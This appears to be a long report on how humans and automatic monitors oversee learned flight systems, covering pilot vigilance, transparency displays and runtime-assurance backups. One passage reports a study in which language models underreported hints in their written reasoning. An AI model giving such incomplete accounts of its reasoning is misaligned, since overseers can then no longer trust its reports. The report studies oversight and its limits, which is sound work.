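In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, monitor arrivals and approaches in a full-motion simulator. The pilots missed 35 of 142 altitude calls, or 25%, and only one pilot made every call. They did no worse at the end of a flight segment than at the beginning. The segments lasted only about 16 minutes, which is short for a vigilance study, although people in laboratory vigilance tasks often show most of their decline within the first 15 minutes.

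The pilots also seldom got to watch without interruption, because they had other duties. They made 82% of the calls that came due while they were free, but only 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment. When they weren't interrupted, their minds tended to wander. The experimenters asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and 36% of the answers concerned something other than the flight. During approaches, the pilots' minds wandered mostly in the gaps between altitude assignments, which did little harm. Arrivals had no such gaps, but the pilots' minds wandered anyway and they missed calls.

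People's minds have more chance to wander when a system is reliable. Casner and Schooler's earlier *Thoughts in Flight* (2014) examined whether pilots would use the time automation saves them to think ahead. According to Pacific Standard's *Automation Has Encouraged the Pilot's Wandering Mind*, the 18 airline pilots, tested in a simulator, did think more about the flight as a whole when they had more automation. But unrelated thoughts were most common, at 25%, when the automation was running and the pilots had no need to touch it. A person overseeing a learned system would spend most of a flight in that situation.

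Observations from real flights are rarer. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) covers 60 scheduled flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every deviation from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, of which 391 were lapses in monitoring, such as a late or missing call. The crews corrected, or at least discussed, only 18% of the 899.

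That figure needs some care, partly because most of the deviations were trivial. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews made them in well under 1% of opportunities. In 140 cases a pilot left out or delayed the "1,000 feet to go" call, which usually made no difference because the autopilot levelled off at the right altitude. A pilot may also notice a colleague's small slip and decide not to mention it. With only one observer on each flight, nobody could check what Berman had missed. Other researchers report higher rates, 36% of errors in an earlier set of airline audits and 63% in a simulator study.

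The share of errors that crews caught varied widely by kind. They caught 14 of 18 errors in setting the autopilot's control panel and 25 of 33 failures of coordination with air traffic control, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots catch an error when its consequences are conspicuous. A wrong heading soon shows on the instruments, and a controller will complain about a missed instruction, but nothing happens when a pilot forgets to verify a setting that was correct. A smooth approach to a taxiway instead of a runway is more like the omitted verification, because it has few conspicuous signs, at least until the aircraft is low. Monitoring lapses can still be serious. Crews omitted required calls on 11 unstable approaches, and eight of those approaches were still unstable after the last point at which they should have been corrected.

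All of these pilots were watching conventional automation or another human, and the altitude they had to call was on a display in front of them. Someone overseeing a learned system may have no such target to check against, so their job is probably harder.

### What an ideal watcher would catch

The rarity of mistakes limits how many of them an overseer should catch, even one who is never tired, complacent or distracted. We can calculate this limit using signal detection theory.

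At each check, the overseer can intervene or leave the system alone. A needless takeover has a cost, but leaving a mistake alone costs much more. The overseer should intervene when the expected cost of waiting is the greater of the two. This happens when the evidence favours a mistake by a factor of more than

β = (odds against a mistake) × (cost of a needless takeover ÷ cost of a miss).

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence here. It is how many times more likely the overseer's impression would be if the system were making a mistake than if it were flying correctly.

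Now suppose that the system makes a mistake in one check out of 10,000, that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a needless takeover, and that *d*′ is 2. This is fairly good sensitivity. If mistakes were as common as correct decisions and both kinds of error cost the same, such an overseer would be right 84% of the time. The odds against a mistake are 9,999 to 1, so

β = 9,999 × 1/1,000 ≈ 10.

The evidence has to favour a mistake ten to one. To turn this into a criterion, let the impressions from correct flying follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let those from mistakes follow the same curve centred on 2. The likelihood ratio reaches β at

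*x* = *d*′/2 + ln β/*d*′ = 1 + 2.3/2 ≈ 2.15.

This threshold is slightly above how bad the average mistake looks, so the overseer catches only about 44% of mistakes. About 1.6% of correct decisions also look bad enough to exceed it. In 10,000 checks, the overseer makes, on average, about 157 needless takeovers and 0.44 justified ones, so only about one takeover in 360 is justified.

Even with the best possible strategy, an overseer who takes over a hundred times will usually be wrong every time. This record might lead the overseer to trust the system more and wait for stronger evidence before taking over, but the share of mistakes caught would then drop below 44%.

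The example assumes that the bell curves have equal spread, the overseer knows the true mistake rate and the penalties for wrong choices, correct choices carry no penalty, and a takeover always works. It also treats each check as a single, independent judgement. A real pilot watches an approach develop, and more evidence can help a great deal. With *d*′ at 3, the ideal overseer catches 77% of mistakes, and with *d*′ at 4, 92%. Four independent looks, each with a *d*′ of 2, would together give a *d*′ of 4. But four looks at the same smooth descent are not independent, so the pilot would do better to look once at the descent and once at the colour of the lights.

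The relative harm of misses and needless takeovers matters as much. If a miss were 100,000 times as harmful as a needless takeover, which is not absurd for an airliner, the same overseer with *d*′ at 2 should catch 98% of mistakes, but would have to break off 56% of good approaches to do it. No airline could operate that way, so an overseer with that sensitivity would be unsuitable as the main protection against such serious mistakes, however hard he or she tried.

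People respond to rarity in the direction the theory predicts. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When such rows were more common, people caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms, as they would if they were demanding less evidence. But 2% is 200 times the rate in the cockpit example, and the experiment doesn't show whether people can set a sensible criterion for an event that most of them will never see.

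### Does a more reliable system still make flying safer?

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies situation awareness and a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, has described an "automation conundrum" in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they need to. They have little reason to check a good system and see few failures they could learn from. When it does fail, they have to work out both what the aircraft is doing and what the system has got wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a related irony in 1983, that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate while taking away their practice.

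A safer system can be worth having even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because accidents depend on the number of mistakes that the system makes and the overseer misses. The ideal watcher from the example, with *d*′ at 2 and a miss still counted as 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, shows how fewer mistakes and a lower catch rate combine.

| Mistakes per 100,000 checks | Share caught | Mistakes missed | Needless takeovers |
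|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 16 | 56,000 |
| 100 | 84% | 16 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 44% | 5.6 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 48 |

The first tenfold improvement doesn't reduce the number of missed mistakes. The system makes fewer mistakes, but the overseer becomes less ready to take over and misses a larger share of them. The benefit comes entirely from fewer needless takeovers. The next tenfold improvement cuts missed mistakes only to about a third. Endsley's point about detection holds in every row, but the total loss from misses and needless takeovers still falls each time.

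Human overseers may do worse than this because, unlike the ideal watcher, they can become complacent. Suppose a vigilant test pilot catches 95 of a system's 100 mistakes and misses five. Developers then make the system ten times as reliable, and a bored line pilot catches only four of the remaining ten. Six mistakes now get through, so the improved system is slightly more dangerous. A tenfold improvement can increase the number of missed mistakes only if the overseer was previously missing fewer than one in ten, because the improved system makes only a tenth as many. The conundrum therefore threatens total safety mainly where oversight has been excellent, and improving the system is almost certainly worthwhile where oversight was already weak.

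The reply also depends on the remaining mistakes being like the ones the developers removed. They may be harder to see, because developers tend to find the obvious ones first. An operator might also use the better safety record to justify flying in worse weather or with one pilot instead of two. In either case, the mistake rate and the overseer's record from earlier flights would no longer be reliable guides to the risk.

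### Which remedies help the overseer?

Shorter watches have the longest experimental record. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in detection over a watch, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate also describe a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller. But in such experiments the task stops during the break. In Casner and Schooler's simulator the aircraft kept descending during an interruption, and pilots who were busy missed more than half of the calls they were supposed to make. Shorter watches therefore require someone else to take over, which is practical for a team at a ground console but not for a lone freight pilot. They also would not address the rarity of failures.

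**Active tasks** give the overseer something to do besides watch. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested two ways of shifting tasks between the automation and the person as conditions change, one based on a model and the other on the person's own performance. Both improved monitoring of the automation. On the same principle, a pilot could fly some approaches by hand, which would also maintain flying skill. The timing matters because each change of control is an opportunity for a new error. Smaller active tasks offer weaker protection. The altitude call, for example, is designed to keep the monitoring pilot involved, but experienced pilots failed it a quarter of the time.

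**Inserted failures** are simulated mistakes that a trainer could add so that the overseer meets a mistake in one of every 1,000 checks instead of one in 10,000. If the overseer from the worked example adjusted fully to the new rate, the share of real mistakes caught would rise from 44% to 84%, but needless takeovers would rise about tenfold. That is a bad trade if the example weighted misses and needless takeovers correctly, because the overseer was already using the best criterion for those weights. Inserting failures makes more sense when a complacent overseer has stopped looking and is missing obvious mistakes. Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 experiment gives some indirect support, since people detected failures better when the automation's reliability varied. The training is best done in a simulator, because in real flight a planted mistake brings the aircraft closer to danger, and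 a pilot who has seen many might take a real one for another exercise.

Measuring attention could show when an overseer has stopped watching. The most direct method is eye tracking, which Jarvis used on 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator, with pilots swapping roles. The paper, *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, noted how little research there had been on the monitoring pilot. Eye tracking is better than Berman's method on real flights, which was to observe which way pilots' heads were turned, but people can look straight at something and fail to take it in while they are talking or listening. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, so that a machine could detect when the person was in difficulty. But workload is only a proxy for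 attention, since an overseer can be working hard on the wrong thing.

A more convincing test is whether the overseer catches mistakes. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report from a seminar of AI, psychology and law researchers, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) include detecting and overriding wrong outputs among the measures of effective oversight. They also observe that many supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are already known from research on automation. Casner described one of these problems in UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, where he called watching a computer work "incredibly trying, if not impossible" to do well.

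Mistakes that rarely occur in service are hard to catch, and their rarity also makes it hard to measure how often people catch them. An overseer would have to catch 29 mistakes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, a catch rate above 90%. At one mistake in 10,000 checks, that would take about 290,000 checks. Researchers could plant 29 mistakes in a simulator over a few days, but pilots there expect something to go wrong, so they would probably catch a larger share than on an ordinary night flight.

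## Does showing the system's reasoning help a pilot catch its mistakes?

In most experiments that measured both, people who saw more of a system's reasoning got better at accepting its correct advice but no better at rejecting its wrong advice. A display is most likely to help a pilot catch a mistake when it shows something the pilot can quickly check against another source, such as which strip of pavement the system has identified as the runway.

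Transparency refers to what a system shows its overseer about what it perceives, why it acts, how confident it is and what it intends to do. IFALPA's *Artificial intelligence in civil aviation*, which summarises a joint position of the international and European pilots' associations, calls for transparent and explainable systems. According to African Pilot (2026), the associations say pilots must be able to understand how AI produces its options, how reliable these are and when they may fail. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, argues that no amount of theoretical training would let a pilot follow such a system's reasoning, so the system needs an added layer to explain that reasoning.

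### What a display can show

Designers often start from the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, by Jessie Chen and colleagues. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) summarises its three levels. The last column of the table applies them to the freight aircraft that lined up with a wet taxiway.

| Level | What the system shows | What the freight pilot might see |
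|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Landing runway 24", with an outline on the camera picture around the pavement it is heading for |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account | The parts of the picture that led it to pick that pavement |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Touchdown in 60 seconds, 98% confident" |

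A warning that the system is near its limits, for example because the rain is heavier than any in its training images, would come under level 3.

The higher levels give the pilot more information, but they don't necessarily make mistakes easier to catch. Here the outline is probably the most useful, because the pilot can see that it surrounds blue lights. The words "runway 24" alone would mislead the pilot, since the system has the right goal and is wrong only about where the runway is. The 98% would give the pilot a reason to doubt what they see. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues cite two experiments that compared the levels and found that more transparency did not necessarily lead to better outcomes.

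A simple display helped an air traffic controller spot an agent's bad judgement. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon, the two agents that NATS instructors had marked like trainees. The display showed which aircraft an agent treated as relevant. One controller noticed that Hawk was allowing for a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, a gap of ten nautical miles takes 50 minutes to close. The controller could work out why Hawk was too cautious without an explanation from the display. But these were early design sessions, which didn't measure how many of the agents' mistakes controllers would miss.

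### How a saliency map can mislead

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. One way to make it is an algorithm called VisualBackProp, which follows the signals from each pixel through the network. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, give the score of a pixel *X* as

φ(*X*) = *c* × γ(*X*) × Σ (product of the activations along each path),

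where γ(*X*) is the pixel's value, *c* is a constant, and the sum covers every path from the pixel to the output. An activation is the strength of the signal on one link of a path. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5 and two paths, one with activations of 0.8 and 0.5 and the other with 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.40 and 0.02, so with *c* set to 1 the score is 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21. The algorithm repeats this for the whole image and shows the high-scoring pixels as bright.

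A bright area shows where strong signals came from, but those signals may not have caused the action, because two strong signals can cancel each other in a later layer and leave the steering unchanged. A better test of cause is to alter the image and see whether the output changes. Chakraborty and Bansal did this by covering the painted side marking, but a pilot cannot do it during an approach.

Even an accurate map of the image regions a network relied on doesn't show how the network used them. If a network mistakes a side marking for the centreline, the map may highlight the marking and the pilot may notice the error. But TaxiNet also estimated that the aircraft was on the centreline in many images taken from the far left of the taxiway. If it was using the correct line but misjudging the aircraft's distance from it, the map would highlight that line and look reassuring despite the error.

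An explanation in words can be unreliable too. *Can We Trust AI Explanations* (2026) put hints in the prompts of 11 language models across 9,154 trials and found that the models systematically underreported the hints in their written reasoning. Telling the models to report hints produced a false positive rate of 68.2% and lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Although language models are not flight controllers, a cockpit assistant that explains itself in sentences might well use a language model.

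### How a confidence figure can mislead

A network that chooses between answers usually ends by giving each one a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. With only two possible answers, runway and taxiway, the confidence in "runway" is

*p* = e^(runway score) / (e^(runway score) + e^(taxiway score)).

Scores of 4 for one label and 1 for the other become confidences of 95% and 5%. The two percentages always add up to 100, so a network with only the labels "runway" and "taxiway" will divide the full 100% between them even when the camera is pointing at a motorway.

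Unfamiliar input can also raise the confidence. Suppose glare on wet pavement doubles the strength of the features used to compute the final scores, and the scores become 8 and 2. The confidence rises to 99.8%, although the glare hasn't made "runway" any more likely to be correct.

TaxiNet estimates distances and angles, so it has no such percentage to display. Engineers can train several networks for the same task and use the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. This works if the networks' estimates differ when they are wrong, but networks all trained on data from clear mornings may make the same mistake in rain.

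*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) recommends giving AI systems well-calibrated confidence in their output. When a well-calibrated system shows 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time. Engineers can check this on test data and adjust the confidence figures, but the adjustment may no longer be right if the data in flight differ from the test data. Calibration is also not enough to help a pilot find rare mistakes. If a system gets 9,999 of every 10,000 approaches right, a display that always reads 99.99% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which approach is wrong.

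### Do people reject more wrong advice?

Many studies of transparency ask people whether they trust or like a system, which doesn't show whether they can catch its mistakes. Researchers can measure that by having the system give some wrong advice.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to agree or choose the other vehicle. In half of the missions, they saw only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. With this fuller display, students could detect the aid's mistakes by noticing a missing symbol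 or a wrong number.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

The fuller display made the students better at telling right advice from wrong (a higher *d*′), but it also made them more inclined to agree, so nearly all of the improvement was in accepting right advice. If their inclination to agree had stayed the same, the higher *d*′ would have raised the share of wrong advice they rejected by about five percentage points. During practice missions without the aid, the students had picked the correct vehicle about 83% of the time. They may therefore have done worse when the advice was wrong than they would have done alone, unless the practice missions were easier.

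This kind of improvement can still be useful in a cockpit. Accepting correct advice is like leaving the system alone when it is flying correctly, and the ideal overseer described earlier made hundreds of needless takeovers for every justified one. A display that prevented some of these needless takeovers would make flights safer and smoother, but it wouldn't help the pilot catch more of the system's mistakes.

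Reviews of the field are more favourable, but they often don't separate catching wrong advice from accepting right advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on the automation. When most advice is right, people can become more accurate just by agreeing more often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports that transparency usually improves accuracy, though some studies found no benefit and others found that accuracy fell because people agreed too readily. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite, greater transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice.

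One reason may be that an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people also saw the separate assessments that the system made from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. People still followed the advice more often when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. A cockpit display that showed two parts of a system agreeing could also make pilots more likely to follow its advice, even if both parts had learned from the same flawed data.

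Mishra and colleagues also review earlier work on explanations, including a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance but adding explanations to the AI's answers did not improve it further. Several studies found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. But in one study, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. That fits another finding they cite, that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether it comes with an explanation.

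A medical study had similar results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared transparent and opaque AI help for people marking arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. Those with transparent help scored 18% better on average on a measure that counts both missed events and false alarms. The advantage was about 30% when they used the AI as a quality-control check. But they could go back to the recording without the time pressure a pilot faces when an aircraft is losing height.

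**Confidence labels** made no overall difference to accuracy in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the aid was right exactly that often. Even so, the labels made the confident mistakes harder to catch. People rejected only 64% of the wrong advice when the aid was highly confident, compared with 74% when it was somewhat confident.

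Tatasciore and colleagues also describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used a decision aid to choose how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to over-rely on it than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 56 students tried to avoid collisions between simulated ships with advice from an aid. Those who saw a figure for the aid's confidence accepted 61% of its wrong advice, against 51% for those who did not, though this difference could be due to chance. The figures were not very informative. The display showed 65–69% confidence on hard problems, where the aid was right 59% of the time, and 75–80% on easy ones, where it was always right. A display with a larger difference in confidence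 between hard and easy problems might have worked better.

Explaining the system beforehand may be more promising, and it takes no time during the flight. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that the aid took account of safety, efficiency and the collision rules. The students accepted 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in an earlier study. They also followed its turn recommendations more often overall, 72% of the time instead of 66%. But the aid's method also changed between the studies, and each student saw only four wrong recommendations, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed.

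### Cockpit studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent cockpit studies have used real pilots but haven't settled whether showing the system's reasoning helps them catch its mistakes. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a trial by the German aerospace centre DLR in autumn 2025. Twenty-one commercial pilots flew three situations in a simulator, each with and without an AI assistant called AIR-DA. One aim was to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust. The account doesn't mention any planted mistakes by the assistant, and a trial without them can measure pilots' trust but can't test whether they would notice when the assistant is wrong.

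*A Pilot Study*, a simulator study presented in 2025 by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, does show how bad advice can affect pilots. It recreated two kinds of mountain accident with 23 pilots. Some had a chat assistant that could access aircraft manuals and other flying material. It was built on Claude 3 Opus, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. The others had LISA, which compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gave short alerts without being asked.

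In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power and the correct decision was to reject the take-off. None of the pilots with the chat assistant did so, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second, the aircraft had no faults but had to climb out of a hot, high-altitude airport surrounded by mountains. All of the pilots with LISA reached a safe altitude, compared with 36% of those with the chat assistant. Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to the chat assistant's advice.

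The study is good evidence for short, timely alerts but weaker evidence against explanations. LISA differed from the chat assistant in several ways, including the timing of its messages and its information about similar accidents, and no group received LISA's alerts with reasons attached. The pilots were also flying the aircraft themselves, and LISA alerted them to hazards they had missed, whereas a person overseeing a learned flight system has to catch the system's mistakes.

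### MIT's Air-Guardian

Air-Guardian, the system for which Yin and colleagues at MIT used saliency maps, also has the software watch the pilot. An eye tracker measures where the pilot is looking. The software compares this point with the weighted centre of the network's saliency map, found by averaging the pixels' positions with the brighter ones counting for more. The pilot normally flies, but if the two points are too far apart, the network takes over. (The formula printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text describes this rule.)

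A weighted centre makes sense only if the map has one main bright area. With two equally bright spots on opposite sides of the image, the centre is in the middle, where there may be nothing of interest. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose maps clearly highlighted the goal. A more common type gave maps with many highlights, which would have made the comparison less useful.

In the simulator, six people who had not trained for the task each flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. The guardian cut the collision rate from 46% to 23%. In field tests, six people flew a drone towards a red camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight times without. With the guardian, the drone's top speed was about 30% lower on average, and it strayed about a sixth less from the straight line to the chair.

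The combination flew better than novices alone in these tests, but comparing attention may not be the reason. A network that flies better than a novice might reduce collisions regardless of what triggers it to take over. Yin and colleagues used untrained people in the simulator because their network was no better than a professional pilot. They also acknowledge that the system cannot fully guarantee safety if it doesn't check the pilot's commands when the pilot and the network are attending to the same place.

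The tests also did not measure whether a pilot who saw the saliency map would catch the network's mistakes. Air-Guardian treats a difference between the pilot's attention and the network's as a sign that the pilot is wrong. On the freight aircraft's approach, the pilot might be looking at the real runway while the network's map was centred on the taxiway. Air-Guardian's rule would then take control away from the pilot. It might be safer to use the comparison to alert the pilot that the network is using a different part of the scene, and let the pilot decide what to do. But nobody knows yet how often that alert would be useful or how many false alarms it would produce.

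### A display for a system that keeps learning

If a system changes as it learns, the pilot's knowledge of it can go out of date. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that displays what the system has learned. The system compares position estimates from GPS, a laser sensor and an inertial unit, and warns the pilot when one seems unreliable. It always warns about large errors and never about normal ones. For two levels in between, it learns separately for each sensor whether the pilot wants a warning. It becomes more likely to repeat a warning the pilot accepts and less likely to repeat one the pilot rejects.

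A bar for each sensor shows in red the error levels at which the system will warn, and in green those at which it won't. The pilot can see, for example, that the system has stopped warning about moderate GPS errors, without having to notice that a warning never came. If the pilot doesn't respond to an alert within five seconds, the system can switch to a more reliable sensor by itself, provided the error is within a safety threshold.

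Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the learning with a scripted pilot that followed fixed preferences. The system learned them, but no human took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether pilots would understand the bars. Green could be a poor choice of colour, because a pilot might think it means the sensor is working well, when it means only that the system won't give a warning. Learning from preferences is also risky, because a busy pilot who keeps dismissing correct warnings trains the system to stop giving them, although the compulsory warnings about large errors limit the harm.

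This system learns only when to warn, so a few coloured bars can show what it has learned. Summarising how retraining had changed a network's flying would be much harder, especially if the network, like TaxiNet, had got better in some places and worse in others.

### Full explanations or short statements?

The best argument for showing the system's reasoning is that a pilot can't always tell by looking whether a surprising action, such as an early turn, is a mistake. Pilots can also learn from the reasoning how the system tends to fail.

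The main argument against showing the system's reasoning is that a pilot may not have time to use it. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment took more than ten seconds to reach a correct decision with the fuller display, and they had no aircraft to fly. Even a taxiing pilot may have less time than that to notice a mistake and recover. A simple map can also show more than the pilot needs. MIT's *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* (2023) mentions feedback that a bar might be a more intuitive way to show when Air-Guardian takes control. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a study of a cockpit guidance system, recommends giving pilots only concise, essential information and telling them when the system is uncertain, though it says these ideas need further testing.

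Short statements seem better for use in flight, and they can still include a reason. A pilot can read "Turning left, traffic two o'clock, three miles" in a couple of seconds and know where to look. "Turning left, 97% confident" is just as short but gives the pilot nothing to check. Longer explanations are better suited to training and post-flight reviews, when there is time to test whether they are true.

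If the system gives reasons, it should probably also state what it intends to do, so that the pilot doesn't have to infer it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that additional information improved people's decisions only when the system also gave a recommendation. Showing what the system perceives throughout the flight may also help. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, contrast systems that make pilots reason backward from a recommendation with ones that continuously help them evaluate their surroundings, even in normal flight. A freight pilot who had seen the system outline the runway on hundreds of approaches would be more likely to notice when it outlined something else.

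A display of the system's reasoning can help only if the pilot looks at it, and automation complacency makes this less likely after hundreds of good landings. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 articles and concluded that transparency is only a step towards oversight, because the overseer must also be able to intervene.

An audible warning that the system is near its limits could get the attention of a pilot who isn't looking. It is also the hardest item to provide, because something has to detect that the limit is near, and a network that assigns 99.8% confidence to its reading of a wet taxiway will not trigger the warning itself.

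## Can automatic monitors catch what the human misses?

Automatic monitors can catch some mistakes that a human misses, often faster than a human could, but only if the mistakes break a limit that someone has specified. A monitor can stop a learned flight system from flying too low or pulling too many g, but it won't detect a smooth approach to a taxiway if none of its limits covers the choice of runway.

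### A learned controller with a trusted backup

A runtime monitor can switch control to a backup as well as raise an alarm. In the basic design, a learned controller that engineers don't fully trust flies the aircraft. A much simpler backup controller, which they do trust, can fly a basic manoeuvre such as rolling level and climbing. The monitor compares the aircraft's state with a set of limits and switches to the backup when the aircraft is about to break one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build such systems.

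Engineers like this design because they only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup. That work doesn't get harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and they don't have to repeat it after each retraining. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the design the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers such as neural networks. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the design adds to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace that confidence.

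The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. Suppose an aircraft is 300 feet above its minimum allowed altitude and sinking at 200 feet per second. If the backup can pull up with one extra g, or about 32 feet per second squared, it needs 200² ÷ (2 × 32) = 625 feet to stop the descent. The aircraft hasn't broken the limit yet, but the backup can no longer prevent it from doing so. The monitor therefore has to switch while the aircraft is still high enough for the backup to stop the descent in time.

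Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, or the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight and switch to it if the simulated path comes too close to a limit. Simulation is more practical for complicated aircraft, but its errors can grow the further ahead it looks. The simulated path also has to end somewhere safe. An aeroplane can't stop as a car can, so its path has to end in one it can keep flying, such as a level circle in clear air.

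Both methods depend on a mathematical model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft behaves very differently from the model, perhaps because it has ice on its wings, the guarantee no longer holds.

Engineers also have to decide when the backup should return control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, control may switch back and forth between the two, or the learned controller may repeat its mistake. Engineers can instead keep the backup in control until a further condition is met or a human has assessed the problem.

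### What happens in a safety trip

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that has carried several AI pilots, has a system of safety trips, which automatically disconnect an experimental controller when the aircraft approaches a monitored limit. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Force left the system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to carry machine-learning models.

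*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists some of the quantities that such a system may watch, including airspeed, roll rate, g-load, the wing's angle to the airflow, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The limits on these quantities enclose a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's own, which leaves the safety pilot some room to recover the aircraft after the system trips.

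When the X-62A nears a limit, its safety trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. The aerospace company Calspan (2022) explains that this is possible because the test software runs alongside the original flight control computer rather than replacing it.

Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting". A pilot almost has to take a breath, because "things still look like they're going bad initially". The aircraft may still be banked steeply or pointing at the ground when the trip occurs, and stabilising it takes time. Gray said the trips protect the aircraft very well, and that every test flight with an AI pilot had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

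The trips are only one layer of protection. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another.

| Layer | What it watches | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Software filter | Distance to the other aircraft and to the edge of the test area | Adjust the network's commands |
| Safety trips | The aircraft's own motion, such as its speed and angle to the airflow | Disconnect the network and the filter |
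| Safety pilot | Everything the filter watches, plus rules that are hard to express as fixed limits | Take control at any time |

One of the pilot's rules is about the other aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it. Crossing the jet wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The network would learn in training to avoid the jet wash, but no software would enforce the rule in flight.

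The test plan also allowed flights only in daylight and good weather, with no other aircraft nearby. If one came near, the safety pilot would take over. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the pilots or the ground crew would notice anything outside the planned conditions. The software thus handled the limits that engineers could specify in advance, and people had to handle everything else.

### Control barrier functions

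A safety trip disconnects the controller completely. A filter can instead change its commands by just enough to keep the aircraft safe. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, written *h*, which measures how much margin the aircraft has left. When *h* is positive the aircraft is within the limit, and when *h* is zero it is on the limit. The filter accepts a command *u* in state *x* only if

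d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

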